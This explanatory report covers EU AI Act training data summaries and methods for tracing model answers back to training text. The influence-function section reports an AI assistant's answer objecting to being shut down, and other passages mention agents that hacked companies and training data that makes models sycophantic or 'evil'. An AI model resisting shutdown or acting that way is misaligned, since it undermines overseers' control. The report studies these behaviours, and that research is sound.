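Both teams also fine-tuned already trained models instead of pretraining new ones, and they used far more text about a single claim than most corpora contain. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically adopted a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. One retracted article among thousands of sound ones on the same drug is unlikely to have much effect on a model, so the risk is again greatest for obscure treatments.

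Labels are still worth keeping outside the training text. Models rejected most of the invented claims when the prompt included the warnings, and Gracia found that larger models almost always chose the corrected legal wording when the prompt labelled and dated both versions. A developer can therefore store retraction notices and dates in the model's retrieval index and repeat the notice on every passage. The developer should also test whether any labelled text left in the corpus has done harm, by asking the trained model about the drug without mentioning the trial and comparing its answers with those of a matched control trained without the retracted articles.

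## What published training data summaries reveal

Developers have now published enough training data summaries under the EU's AI Act to test supporters' claim that such summaries let a hospital or law firm judge a model before relying on it. The best summaries would let a lawyer track down known errors in the training text, but most of the others leave out the websites and dataset versions needed to start looking.

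### How researchers grade a summary

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, drew up 242 questions for grading a summary against the European Commission's form. An assessor marks each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. The team's *Methodology* (2026) also gives each question a weight from 1 to 25. Providing contact details has a weight of 5, for example, and dating the latest update has a weight of 1. The score is

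score = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the mark for question i, wᵢ is its weight, and the sums cover only the questions that apply. If there were just two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a developer who answered only the heavier one would score 96, and one who answered only the lighter one would score 4.

Each summary gets a transparency score, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, based on whether the intended readers can find and understand it. A score of 80 is a B+, 60 is a C+, 40 is a D+, and anything under 25 is an F.

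The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not whether the answers are true. The assessors accept an entry as correct unless something else in the document contradicts it. They also treat optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who go beyond the minimum, so a low score does not prove that a developer broke the law. In the original study, one person scored each summary and then reviewed the scores with a second person. They recorded no disagreements, but having two people score each summary separately would have been a better test of the scoring.

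One ticked box can change a summary's grade, because the scoring leaves out questions that don't apply. For the first version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, the detailed questions about crawlers did not apply, and the summary scored 92.9 for transparency. For version 1.5, the developers ticked "Yes" to using crawlers but gave no details. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the new summary scored 2.35 for that part and 54.24 overall. If the developers had ticked "No", the summary would probably have scored around 90 without disclosing anything more. By December the Lab had raised the overall score to 86.

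### From five summaries to eighty

In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish training data summaries began to apply to new models, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four documents labelled as summaries. They also graded a file on Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the summary form.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9 | 97.1 |
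| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0 | 71.1 |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0 | 94.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3 | 24.5 |

Bria AI scored high partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires few details. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

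OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries in March, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google had described their training data very briefly in their model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and test results. In 2023, Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave ten large developers an average score of 37 out of 100. None of the ten earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its training data, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). Those scores predate both the EU and California laws, so they are a baseline and don't show what developers disclose now.

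The number of summaries rose quickly as fines approached. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.5 by late June. Its current versions are dated 29 July for GPT-5.5 and 30 July for GPT-5.2, just before enforcement began on 2 August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for 7 August. By early December the total had reached 80, with 46 missing, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

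The Lab decided which summaries were missing, and the EU's AI Office may disagree. For instance, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab accepts that OpenAI might not need a second summary if it built Sol from Luna, but counts Sol as a separate model because both are powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risks. The 80 summaries also include some for older models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1, whose deadline is August 2027. Dividing 80 by 126 therefore doesn't give a compliance rate.

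The Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by December. Eleven got a B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 got a D+ or worse. The ten that got at least a B+ on both scores came from six developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. In August, the Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but others had since begun to take part. DeepSeek's summary for its V4 models got a D+ on both scores and a zero for the part on crawling.

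### A Swiss summary and an American one

The table compares the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The scores in the last row come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

| Part of the form | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
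|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Newest data | 28 April 2026, for pretraining | "Some data" from no later than 6 August 2026 |
| Languages | More than 1,000, with links to the datasets | Strong in English, with EU and other languages |
| Large public datasets | 18 named, each with its licence | Common Crawl |
| Private datasets | None | Yes, from unnamed third parties |
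| Crawled websites | "Yes", with no details | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of website but no names |
| User data | None | ChatGPT and Codex conversations, which OpenAI "may use" |
| Synthetic data | "Yes", with no details | Written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
| Cleaning | Filters for toxicity, quality, personal details and website opt-outs, with much of the code public | Filters for quality, safety, duplicates and personal details |
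| Transparency and usefulness in December | 86 and 96 | 66 and 47 |

The Swiss summary describes datasets much better, while OpenAI's gives more detail about crawlers and synthetic text. Website owners can at least see from OpenAI's collection period when GPTBot might have visited.

The Swiss developers also gave the exact size of their training data, which the form does not require. Maynard compared 11 summaries and found that GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all fell in the top size range, which has no upper limit. The non-profit Open Future writes in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that it had proposed precise figures for size and composition, but that the AI Office settled for broad ranges.

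OpenAI avoids the question about commercial licences from copyright holders. The Swiss document has boxes for "Yes" and "No", but OpenAI's version has a third box, "Other", which OpenAI ticked. It added that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. A newspaper publisher could not tell from this answer whether any rival had sold OpenAI its articles for training.

### Gaps that recur

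In August the Lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires a list of the main ones. OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra, for example, lists "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Little seems to have changed since, as by December the Lab had scored 51 summaries on the usefulness of their crawling section, and 44 of them got 39 or less out of 100. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners could not tell which program to block.

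Most developers say they used Common Crawl, but don't say which of its periodic versions. A reader who knew the version could look up a page in it and see whether the copy dated from before or after the page was corrected.

Other answers are hard to use because their wording is hedged. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, and OpenAI wrote that its measures against such content "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, so a reader cannot tell whether either company applied a particular filter to the model in question.

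A single document can also cover several models. Google published one for the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", although the Lab says there were significant differences in how Google trained them. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and these summaries often differ in important ways. OpenAI writes that its disclosures for GPT-6 Astra also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A hospital that tested one version and later received an update could not tell from the summary whether OpenAI had changed the mix of data.

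Readers may struggle to find the summaries. The Lab came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and OpenAI links its summaries from a general help page on the AI Act. In *Recommendations* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz suggest that the AI Office host every summary on one website, with an online form to guide developers. The website would also show which models lacked a summary if the AI Office listed every model that needed one.

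### What a hospital or law firm could learn

A hospital could not learn from either summary which patients the medical text describes. The Swiss developers name MedTrinity, a collection of 25 million medical images with descriptions, so the hospital could at least look up where the images came from. OpenAI writes only that its corpus is meant to have "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) marked down an earlier OpenAI summary for giving no national, regional or demographic details. But the form requires these details only if the developer has them readily available, so OpenAI may have complied on this point.

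The Swiss summary would be more useful to a law firm because it names MultiLegalPile and a collection of Swiss case law, both of which the firm could open to see which countries and courts they cover. SpeakLeash, the group behind the Polish model Bielik, used an optional box to explain that its data focuses on Polish and EU law and administration and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. A Polish law firm would learn more about coverage from that box than from OpenAI's seven-page summary.

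Dates are among the most useful entries. Suppose a medical society changed a drug guideline in June 2026. Apertus 1.5 could not have learned the change in pretraining, because its data stops on 28 April, so a hospital would know to supply the new guideline with each question. The hospital could not be sure whether GPT-6 Astra had learned it, because OpenAI's crawl ended in about May but some of its other data may run to August. For both models, the latest date does not show how much of the text is recent, since a corpus that ends in 2026 can still consist mostly of articles from before 2015.

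Neither developer mentions removing retracted articles, repealed laws or wording that a legislature has since corrected. They were not required to disclose this, and OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the optional box where it could have. Their filters for quality and toxicity are unlikely to remove such material, since a retracted trial usually reads like any other.

The Swiss summary does, however, allow an outsider to investigate. Gracia found uncorrected errors in EU law in MultiLegalPile and FineWeb-2, which are both on the Swiss list. The developers kept only the parts of MultiLegalPile with permissive licences and filtered both datasets further, so a lawyer would have to check which errors survived and could then ask Apertus about the provisions concerned. GPT-6 Astra may have been trained on the same passages, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell. The developer that discloses more therefore has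 more known faults, which gives developers a reason to disclose less. A buyer should not treat the lack of known errors in OpenAI's data as a sign that it is cleaner.

The summaries also give little detail about fine-tuning. OpenAI reports that it worked with "experienced professionals" on examples of knowledge work, but does not say whether any were doctors or lawyers, how many examples they wrote or who checked them. The Swiss developers have published the code that prepared the fine-tuning data for their first version and promise the same for version 1.5. If another company later trains a model further on medical notes, it will usually not report them either, because few such companies reach the EU's threshold.

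A careful buyer can still use a vague summary to decide what to ask. OpenAI's suggests several questions for a hospital to put to the company before signing a contract:

- Which versions of Common Crawl did it use?
- Which medical journals and guidelines did it include, and from which years?
- Did it check them against a list of retractions, and when?
- Did doctors write or check any of the medical examples?

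### The developers' defence and the EU's inquiry

In January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required, as Blankvoort and colleagues report. OpenAI now says it publishes its summaries "in accordance with our obligations".

The developers have a reasonable case. The AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the Commission designed the form to protect trade secrets. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of the form's rule on listing the top 10 per cent of domains. Even Blankvoort and colleagues, who study such documents professionally, struggled to decide what an ideal answer to some questions would be. They also found that the form's open-ended questions produced very different kinds of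 answer.

That defence justifies broad size ranges and missing demographic details better than it justifies leaving websites unnamed. Whatever the exact scope of the 10 per cent rule, it requires domain names, and a list of website types doesn't provide them. A need for secrecy also doesn't explain why developers don't say which version of a public archive they used, when competitors can download it for free.

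xAI is fighting California's disclosure law in court, but it has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model. The public datasets section of the Grok 4.5 summary scored 7 for transparency and 0 for usefulness. This suggests that companies can accept the EU form as long as they answer it vaguely.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU had asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had ignored earlier informal requests, but she did not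 name them. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply. It can also order specific changes and, as a last resort, fine a company for breaking the rules.

These requests are separate from the AI Office's better-known inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 16 November, the AI Office updated the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, the Lab still described the investigation of summaries as under way. The investigation's outcome will probably depend on whether the Office treats a vague answer as a breach or pursues only the developers that published nothing. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers'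 models. A firm that tunes a general model for hospitals could presumably use it to complain about a summary that leaves out information the firm needs.

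## Whether a model's answer can be traced to its training text

A training data summary describes a whole corpus, but a doctor who gets a false answer wants to know which document caused it. If developers could trace answers to their sources, they would also know what to remove. But "source" can mean three different things. Suppose a model generates the claim that a drug halves deaths from sepsis, a finding from a trial article that a journal has since retracted. A news report in the corpus may contain exactly those words. The retracted article supports the claim, but in different words. The main cause of the answer may be hundreds of sound articles about similar drugs that do save lives. A method that finds one of these sources can miss the others, and deleting the news report might not change the answer.

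### Text with the same words

The simplest approach is to search the corpus for phrases from the answer. OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches the full training data of the largest model, which comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence.
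2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To score a stretch, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the corpus. Long stretches with rare words score lowest, and those are the ones it keeps.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and the answer, giving rare words more weight.

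The search is fast because the institute sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program finds where a piece of the answer would fall in that order and compares it with the entries on either side, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Answers averaging 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds each.

A user can open each matching document and often find the address of the original web page. This could show, for example, that a claim about sepsis also appears in a press release. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused or supports the answer. The words "vaccines cause autism" would match both a blog that makes the claim and a fact-check that quotes it to refute it.

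Exact matching also fails when the model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared. Paraphrased medical advice would probably cause the same problem.

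### Text that supports the answer

An auditor would want to find the retracted trial even if the model had reworded its findings. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested how well a program can do this. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, so that no model could have learned the facts elsewhere. They then continued pretraining nine open models on the articles and reworded versions of them, and asked five short questions about each article.

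For each answer, a program had to rank the documents by how likely they were to support it. The collection included "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject and style but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. A program that looked only for similar text would rank these highly.

Li and colleagues trained their own ranker on answers whose sources they knew, then tested it on articles it had not practised on. It gives each pair of answer r and document D a similarity score s, and training lowers

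loss = −log [ e^s(r, D⁺) / ( e^s(r, D⁺) + Σ e^s(r, D) ) ]

where D⁺ is a correct source and the sum runs over wrong documents, including the anti-documents. If the correct source scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0, the fraction in brackets is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Training pushes it towards 1.

The table shows how often a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

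| Type of question | Best existing method | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Li and colleagues gave the existing methods an advantage in this comparison by picking the best of eleven separately for each model and type of question. But the eleven did not include BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight. This is a serious omission because *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that BM25 was better at finding text that states a fact than the best method based on a model's internal calculations.

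The new ranker still missed the source of nearly half the answers, and of more than four in five answers to indirect questions. It also searched a collection of only thousands of articles, whereas the OLMo corpus has billions of documents. Even when it succeeds, it returns a whole document, so a person still has to find the relevant sentence.

### Text that caused the answer

The direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to remove it, retrain the model and ask again. Nobody can do this for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

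I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the answer. L is the loss, and ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Dividing the score by the number of training documents estimates how much the loss on the answer would rise if the developer removed z and retrained. A positive score therefore means the document made the answer more likely.

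Suppose a model has only two parameters, and ∇L(q) for the answer about sepsis is (2, 1). ∇L(z) is (3, 0) for the retracted article and (1, 2) for a report on a similar drug. Suppose also that H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, which means the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second.

| Document | Score ignoring curvature | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted article | 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 | 6 / 4 + 0 / 1 = 1.5 |
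| Report on a similar drug | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 | 2 / 4 + 2 / 1 = 2.5 |

Removing the retracted article would hardly move the first parameter, because sharp curvature means that the rest of the corpus strongly constrains it. The article looks more important if one ignores curvature.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of H with a combination of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this cuts 256 trillion entries to 32 million.

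In one test, researchers looked for the training text that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top results included a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so there may be no single document for a curator to delete.

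Influence scores also fell almost to zero when a passage gave the key phrases in the opposite order, so the method might miss an article that mentions the deaths before the drug. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the corpus, and they note that the scores poorly match what happens when someone removes a document and retrains the model. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the technique performed poorly on a range of tasks, and suggested that earlier successes owed more to the choice of cases than to the technique.

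In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test on small models. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that linked certain pairs of names, such as Paris and France. For the facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences.

Across two corpora and three versions of the method, at most 35 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained both names. With one version on Wikipedia, 19 per cent contained both names and 66 per cent contained only one. This does not prove the scores wrong, because a model may learn that Paris is a likely answer to questions about capitals from thousands of sentences that never mention France.

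The retraining result suggests that deleting documents may not be enough to fix a model. The full Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus covered well, and only 261 of those were lost when the model was retrained without the linking sentences. Some of the others may have survived because the filter missed an unusual wording, or because the model could guess well on a multiple-choice test. Still, a developer who deletes every document that states a false claim should test the retrained model before assuming that the claim has gone.

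Influence scores seem more useful for finding examples that change a model's general behaviour. Paulo and colleagues used them to pick examples of bad advice that made a model more or less misaligned. But the most influential examples differed from model to model, and the team could not work out what they had in common, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each new model. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a comparison in which no attribution method was best on every task.

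### Teaching a model to name its source

Developers can also prepare for tracing by adding markers to the data before they train a model. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with inferring a source afterwards, which works on existing models but gives only probabilities.

DebugLM is one of the latter. The web addresses described earlier were meant to help a model learn, but these tags are for the developer to read. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, gave each dataset its own tag and trained the model on every example in two forms. One was the ordinary question x and answer y. In the other, a special marker came before the question and the dataset's tag came after the answer. The total loss was

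L = L(y | x) + β × L(y, tag | marker, x)

where β sets how much the tagged form counts. Users see normal answers, and a developer who adds the marker also sees a tag.

With five datasets, two 8-billion-parameter models named the right dataset about 96 per cent of the time. A separate small model trained to classify finished answers by dataset was right about 98 per cent of the time. DebugLM had a clear advantage when the answer was a single letter, which gives an outside program almost no text to analyse. It also beat the text-matching methods when Mo and colleagues replaced one dataset's tag with 199 tags for individual authors.

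A correct tag, which Mo and colleagues present as tracing behaviour to its origin, could mean only that the model recognised the kind of question, because the main tests used questions that the models had not trained on. The datasets were also easy to tell apart, since one covered invented authors, another medical consultations and a third common misconceptions. If a hospital combined two sets of cardiology notes that made the same false claim, the tag might be little better than a guess.

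Developers can also use the tags to make the model refuse questions related to a particular dataset, by putting that dataset's tag in the prompt. In tests, the model refused these questions almost every time and still answered the others. A developer who found errors in a medical dataset could respond quickly this way, although the model would also refuse questions that the dataset answers correctly. Adding DebugLM to a finished model requires more training, and nobody has shown that it works with millions of sources. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

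### Predicting the effect before training

Tracing would be less necessary if developers could spot harmful examples before training on them. *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced one way to do this. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Developers can find it by comparing the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it does not.

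For each training example, the developer then calculates the projection difference:

d = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the question, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the answer the model would give by itself, and a is the model's average internal activity for each answer. If the training answer scores 4 on sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 1, d is 3, and training on the example will probably make the model more sycophantic. Averaging d over all the examples gives a score for the dataset. Subtracting the score of the model's own answer matters because training on an example that resembles what the model already does will change the model little.

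Having the model write its own answers takes time. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the activity at the end of the question instead. Models lost much of their resistance to harmful requests after training on the 1,000 examples the method rated riskiest, but not after the 1,000 it rated safest.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared projection difference with influence functions on datasets in which half the examples were bad. Projection difference took 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples made the models' answers less "evil", as judged by a language model. Projection difference beat influence functions on bad medical advice but was less reliable on faulty solutions to maths problems, which look nothing like "evil" text.

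They also tried real conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of them raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. An even simpler version, which ignores the model's own answers, selected the safest 5 per cent of the data. Training on only that data gave a score of 0.8, and the model lost none of its ability to follow instructions. These differences are small, but they suggest that much of the other 95 per cent was unnecessary.

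A content filter checks whether an example is harmful in itself, so it can pass one that looks harmless but shifts the model's behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found such examples without using a model's internal activity. Its method has a language model read a dataset and rate how strongly it pushes towards each of 16 faults, then combines the ratings with data on how often each fault appears. Given one dataset that led to a fault and one that did not, the method would rate the harmful one as riskier about 80 per cent of the time. The best language model did so 65 per cent of the time when simply asked for a forecast.

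The team then mixed 500 good examples with 250 of flattering business advice and 250 of deliberately poor coding help. A language model given the forecasts removed the bad examples more accurately than one without them. It also caught some that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had passed.

The benefits after training are less certain. Removing the flagged conversations from a set of 1,000 ordinary ones that had also passed OpenAI's filter led to the least misbehaviour in multiple-choice tests of four models, with one tie. But the results were mixed when the team compared this with removing the same number at random, and longer conversations with one of the models showed no clear improvement.

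Both kinds of screening test for a change in the model's character. Training on a calm, well-written sentence with an outdated drug dose may not make a model flattering or malicious, so developers would still need to check the facts in the training text.

### Who can use these methods

| Method | What it finds | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Documents with the same words | The whole corpus |
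| DataDignity's ranker | Documents that support the answer | The corpus, the model's parameters and practice answers with known sources |
| Influence functions | Documents that probably affected the answer | The corpus and the parameters |
| DebugLM | The dataset that the answer resembles | Control over training |
| Persona vectors | Examples likely to change a trait | The new training text and the parameters |
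| Alignment forecasting | Datasets likely to cause a fault | The new training text and the model's answers to test questions |

Most of these methods therefore serve a company's own staff, or researchers who work on fully open models such as OLMo. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that publishing the parameters alone is not enough, because they contain no links back to the documents. A regulator or auditor could use most of the methods if a developer gave it confidential access.

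People outside the company that developed a closed model can find only indirect evidence of where an answer came from. If the developer's summary of its training data names Common Crawl, they can search public copies of it for phrases from the answer. A match shows that the text was available, but the developer may have filtered it out before training. A live web search can show whether a claim has support today, but not where the model learned it.

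Distinctive errors are better clues to what a model trained on. Gracia found web pages that give the number of a network setting as 51 instead of 53. A model that repeatedly answers 51 has probably trained on one of the uncorrected copies, though nobody outside the model's developer could say which. Publishers can create similar clues by hiding markers in their text before they release it. Mo and colleagues note that such markers show only whether a developer used the dataset, not whether the dataset affected a particular answer.

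Companies that fine-tune a closed model can at least search the text they added. If a hospital's fine-tuned model gives a false answer, the hospital can ask the original model the same question. If the original gives the same false answer, cleaning the hospital's notes is unlikely to be enough. If it doesn't, the hospital can search the notes it used for fine-tuning for the claim, remove the suspect ones and train again.
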